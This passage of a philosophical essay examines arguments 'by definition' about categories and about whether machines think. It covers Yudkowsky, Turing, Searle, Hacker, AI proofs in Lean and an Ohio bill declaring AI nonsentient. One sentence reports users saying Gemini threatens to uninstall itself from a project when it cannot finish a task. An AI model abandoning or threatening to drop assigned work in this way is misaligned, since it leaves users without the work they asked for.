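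Davis accepts that several groupings can be legitimate. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined body, but would be wrong to guess that they lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. For Davis, a boundary must capture some pattern in how properties occur together. People's values may affect which properties they pay attention to, but not which ones occur together.

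He also rejects the idea that people can redraw a category and still predict just as well. Suppose things called Foos cluster around the numbers (1, 2, 3) and things called Quuxes around (2, 4, 6). Someone extends "Foo" to cover both groups, and then meets a thing whose first number is 2. If they reasoned only from the new category, and the two groups were the same size, they would guess the averages for the other two numbers, 3 and 4.5. They can guess 4 and 6 only by keeping the old distinction in mind, whatever they call it.

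In another of Davis's examples, a worker asks for a promotion and becomes Vice President of Sorting, with the same duties, the same boss and the same $9.50 an hour. Davis measures what happens when many employers do this, using mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Davis writes that this equation holds "by definition", which is a sound mathematical use of the phrase. At first, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a humble title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. The title then reveals the pay exactly, providing 0.918 bits of information. If employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid workers, the information the title provides about pay falls to about 0.25 bits.

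The calculation shows how much the new titles harm people who rely on them, but not whether some benefit outweighs the harm. Alexander thinks kindness can justify an odd boundary. Davis thinks that people who want a different label are usually unhappy about the facts behind it, so changing the label deceives them without helping. This argument is persuasive for job titles. Whether it holds for transgender people is an empirical question about what relieves their distress, and neither writer can answer it by analyzing categories.

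Alexander and Davis are closer than they first appear. In December 2019, Alexander added a note telling readers to worry about how they define words, because the territory usually suggests only a few plausible definitions. Davis, in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, called Yudkowsky's original dismissal of the idea that dolphins are fish "sloppy and flawed". They still disagree about whether anything besides better prediction can justify a boundary, but neither would let anyone settle the matter "by definition". Alexander holds that someone who says a transgender man is by definition a woman is only citing a convention, which other people may want to change. Davis writes that "trans women are women" needs an argument on the empirical merits, and that nobody can simply define it to be true.

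A commenter on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Where to Draw the Boundary?* pointed out a further problem with Yudkowsky's example. Fish do not form a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. A trout is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark, so ancestry alone cannot justify a list of fish that includes trout and sharks but excludes dolphins. The philosopher Henry Taylor (2019), who thinks the right classification depends on what people want to explain, proposes giving up "fish" as a category in both biology and everyday speech.

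## Can it be true by definition that machines do not think?

Yudkowsky never mentions machines in *Arguing "By Definition"*, but he discusses them in other essays, three of which bear on whether anyone could show by definition that machines do not think.

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing the sums of numbers from zero to one hundred into a giant table. Many philosophers there argue that the calculators only simulate addition. They say no machine can really count, which is why a human has to count thirteen sheep before typing "thirteen".

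The philosophers are right that the calculator lacks something a human adder has, since it returns an error when someone types in two hundred plus two hundred. Yudkowsky compares such machines to tape recorders. But the word "simulating" doesn't identify what is missing. A table of every sum from 0 + 0 to 100 + 100 has 10,201 entries and doesn't include 101 + 1. A machine that stores only the 100 sums of single digits, plus the rule for carrying, can add numbers of any length its memory can hold. The philosophers could call that simulation too, even though its answers would be correct. Yudkowsky's own moral is more about ignorance than definitions. Nobody in the story understands how addition works, and they try many other approaches instead of finding out.

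In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. He suspects their forecasts would conflict if they had to describe what they expected to see without using that term or words like "computers" and "think". He also mentions that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of "intelligence".

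In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), published four months after his post about the phrase "by definition", Yudkowsky argues that AIs do not form a cluster in the way humans do. All humans share a brain architecture, so a few are a good guide to the rest. Two AI designs, however, might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. He considers every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so he advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do. He ends with people who say that anything that works differently than they do is "by definition" not a mind.

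The huge number of possible designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a claim about all of them can still be true. "No design of a trillion bits or less contains two trillion bits" has just as many possible counterexamples, and none of them will ever turn up. But the remark about "by definition" doesn't depend on the number. Suppose someone believes that all minds get bored, then finds a machine that designs bridges for a century without any sign of boredom. They can keep their belief by denying that the machine is a mind, but that doesn't change the machine's ability to design working bridges.

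A commenter complained that Yudkowsky hadn't explained "mind" either. Yudkowsky had counted human brains as minds but not evolution, and had left open whether AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is one. The commenter suggested tabooing "mind".

### The argument in premises

In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbors for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, which is "a higher form of motion of living matter". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells the story as a forerunner of a more famous thought experiment. Its ending relies on a definition, and the general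 form of the argument is:

1. Thinking is by definition something that only a living or conscious being does.
2. No computer is a living or conscious being.
3. So no computer thinks.

This argument is valid, but whether it is informative depends on which of the two adjectives the speaker relies on. If thinking requires life, nearly everyone will grant the second premise, because computers do not grow or metabolize, but then the conclusion adds nothing to the fact that computers aren't alive. If thinking requires consciousness, the second premise is what many people want to know, and they can't use the definition to check it. The argument that Socrates is mortal raised the same dilemma.

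If someone says that machines cannot think by definition, nothing follows about what a computer will do. To get a prediction, the speaker needs another premise, such as that proving a hard theorem requires thinking. It then follows that no computer will ever prove one. If a computer does, the speaker has to give up one of the two premises, and someone who is certain of the definition will probably decide that proving hard theorems never required thinking. That position is consistent, but it means that the prediction depended on the premise about theorems, since the definition is compatible with either outcome.

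People were still denying in 2026 that AI thinks, though not always by definition. Urie's *Why AI Doesn’t Think, Cannot Reason, Isn’t Intelligent* (2026) does so in its title. The subheading of spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) denies only that models think, reason or hallucinate "as humans do", which is a claim about how the models work that researchers can investigate. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think like humans and how to measure machine cognition better. Such measurements would be unnecessary if the matter were true by definition.

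### What is left without the word "think"

Someone who stops using the word "think" can still ask what a machine can do, how it does it, and whether it has experiences. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly separates the questions an owner might ask about a pet dog: whether Rover understands things, whether he is aware of himself, and whether he really feels lonely when he howls.

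By late 2026, the evidence of what machines could do included the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude worked for 11 days, largely on their own, and produced 13 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans gave mathematical guidance only through occasional remarks about what to do next.

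A skeptic could answer that Claude only translated a proof humans had already found. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to do the same, largely agrees about the mathematics. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the new version follows the early literature "and adds nothing". But he was impressed that AI could turn thousands of pages into checked code so quickly.

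The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, is a better answer to this skeptic because there was no existing proof to translate. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had discovered working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Several independent programs had checked it, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

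Someone may say that Claude did not "prove" anything, because only a thinker can prove things. They can then taboo "prove" as well, and describe what happened without the word: Claude produced text that passes the checks. People who had disagreed about whether it would do so were disagreeing about more than a word.

How a machine does something matters partly because it shows where the machine will fail, as with the calculators and their tables. In Claude's early attempts at the Fermat proof, the copies lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of the theorem statements so that each copy could see what to attempt next. These details can help someone predict how Claude would cope with a longer proof, which a dictionary definition of "think" cannot do. How a machine works also matters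 to people who are curious whether machines resemble us. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against expecting them to. Submarines move through water without swimming as humans do, and a robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs.

Whether a machine has experiences is much harder to find out. Masley's *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026) argues that a machine can think and understand without having experiences. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, and phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be that mind. An AI could have access consciousness without feeling anything.

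People are especially tempted to argue by definition here because direct evidence is so hard to get. Users report that Google's Gemini sometimes threatens to uninstall itself from a project when it cannot complete a task. Someone could define "distress" as producing such messages after repeated failure, which would make Gemini distressed by definition, or as a state of an animal's nervous system, which would rule Gemini out. Neither definition shows whether anything feels bad to Gemini. Chalmers and Dennett would disagree about whether anything remains to be found out once people know what Gemini does and how it works, but on either view, whether anything feels bad to Gemini does not depend on how anyone defines "distress".

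Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, but say they grow less certain every year. They also think consciousness might turn out to be tied to an ability such as modeling oneself. If so, they want people to establish the connection openly rather than assume it.

### Turing, Searle and Wittgenstein

Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by considering whether to define "machine" and "think". He wrote that if the ordinary meaning of the words decided whether machines think, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but Urie still disputed such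 claims in 2026.

Turing's replacement question resembles tabooing, which it predates by 58 years, because it is about what an observer would see. It leaves out consciousness. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before playing the game. His proposal is usually summarized as saying that a machine that can pass for human in conversation should count as intelligent. That is harmless as a stipulated definition, but someone who adopts it can't tell from the word "intelligent" whether the machine can drive a car or has feelings.

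The American philosopher John Searle reached a skeptical conclusion without ruling machines out by definition. In his Chinese room thought experiment, devised in 1980, he imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out correct answers, and the people outside assume that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough to give it understanding either.

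The first step comes from imagining the case and noticing that one would not understand Chinese. Critics therefore attack the thought experiment, arguing that Searle may be only one part of a larger system that does understand it. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English. He concluded that people should not trust their intuitions about the parts of such a system.

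In 2010 Searle restated his case in terms closer to a definition, writing that computation "is defined purely formally or syntactically", whereas minds have contents. This is a fair account of what computer scientists mean by a program. It implies that a description of the program leaves out the physical powers of whatever runs it, but not that those powers are insufficient for understanding. Searle never said they had to be insufficient. He held that brains are machines, so some machines think, and that others with the same causal powers could think too. He therefore rejected the idea that machines by definition do not think. Because he allowed that the room could pass Turing's test, Claude's proofs don't refute him.

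Ludwig Wittgenstein came closer to accepting it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he denied that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement. He wrote that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or is like one, though he added that we also say it of dolls. The philosopher Peter Hacker, one of his leading interpreters, developed this into a claim about what mental words mean. People learn to use "thinks", "wants" and "notices" of creatures that hesitate, get bored, enjoy things and look for food, and the meaning of these words depends on that background. For Hacker, saying that a computer thinks is therefore more like misusing the word than making a false report.

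Hacker's conceptual claim is better than the syllogism because he gives reasons for his definition and doesn't rely on a dictionary or a hidden fact about silicon. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to it unless someone draws a prediction from it. Hacker could accept a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and object only to using the verb "think" for what the machine did.

But his claim doesn't exclude every manufactured thing. In *Men, Minds and Machines* (1990), Hacker allowed that people might one day build a being that perceived, desired, suffered and behaved much as we do. He thought this being could reasonably be called animate, and therefore not a machine. Whether such a being could exist is an empirical question. If it did, "machines do not think" would stay true only because people had stopped calling it a machine, much as the student saved "all men are mortal" by declaring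 that Socrates was not a man. Usage may also have changed since Wittgenstein wrote. If enough people now say that Claude is thinking, the word may have acquired a second sense, and Hacker's analysis would apply only to the older one.

### What "AGI" leaves out

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that fit this description would be AGI by definition. People might then infer that it could do any particular job, though the definition requires only that it do most work. They might also infer that it wants to survive or resents its owners, because until recently every highly intelligent thing anyone had met was human, and so "intelligent" carries connotations of ambition and pride. We would have to test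 whether a given system behaves as though it had such motives.

Some inferences of this kind are reasonable guesses. A system that can do most jobs can probably do another. But if Yudkowsky is right about how varied AI designs could be, we can assume little about a system just because it is called "AI".

Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly careful not to argue by definition in their supplement. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and they decline to infer consciousness from it. Yet they write that anything they would call a superintelligence would "necessarily" be extremely good at modeling itself, an ability their definition doesn't include. A system that predicts the world well can plausibly predict itself too, since it is part of the world, but in 2008 Yudkowsky offered AIXI as a counterexample. He called it "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power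 because it couldn't recognize itself in a mirror.

Legg, commenting under that essay, asked for a proof and said that without one the claim was just an opinion. Another commenter guessed that AIXI could learn to print "I recognize myself" if it were rewarded for it. If Yudkowsky was right about AIXI, a system can predict very well without modeling itself well. He and Soares could reply that they include self-modeling in what they mean by "superintelligence", but then they would have to check that a system models itself well before calling it a superintelligence.

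### Declaring machines non-sentient by law

In 2025 Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare every AI system nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". The bill would prohibit granting AI systems legal personhood or considering them conscious or self-aware. They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors, and the owner or user would be responsible for harm they caused. A House committee held three hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026.

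A legislature can decide most of this, because personhood, marriage and liability are legal statuses. If the bill passed, an AI system would by definition not be a person under Ohio law. Claggett's stated aim, according to Fox News, is to keep humans in control of machines, and rules about who owns property and who pays for damage may well help with that.

A legislature cannot, however, settle by definition whether a system is sentient. The words "for all purposes under the laws of this state" limit the Ohio bill's declaration to legal treatment, and within that limit it is accurate, because a court could treat a system as non-sentient whether or not it was. But the declaration would not prevent a future system from suffering if it were able to. The declaration also adds little to the rest of the bill. The law already grants personhood to corporations, which feel nothing, and denies it to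 dogs, which feel pain, so lawmakers can deny it to AI without taking a position on AI's inner life. Utah did so in 2024 with a law that simply bars government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person.

The Ohio bill also defines AI as any system capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". The philosophers in *Artificial Addition* would have agreed with the word "simulating". Under this definition, Claude can simulate solving a problem. The definition leaves open whether Claude can also solve one, although the Lean checkers have accepted its solutions.

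Elsewhere the bill gives less weight to labels. Calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" would not by itself excuse its owner or developer from liability if the system does harm. Owners would still have to show that the system has adequate safety features.
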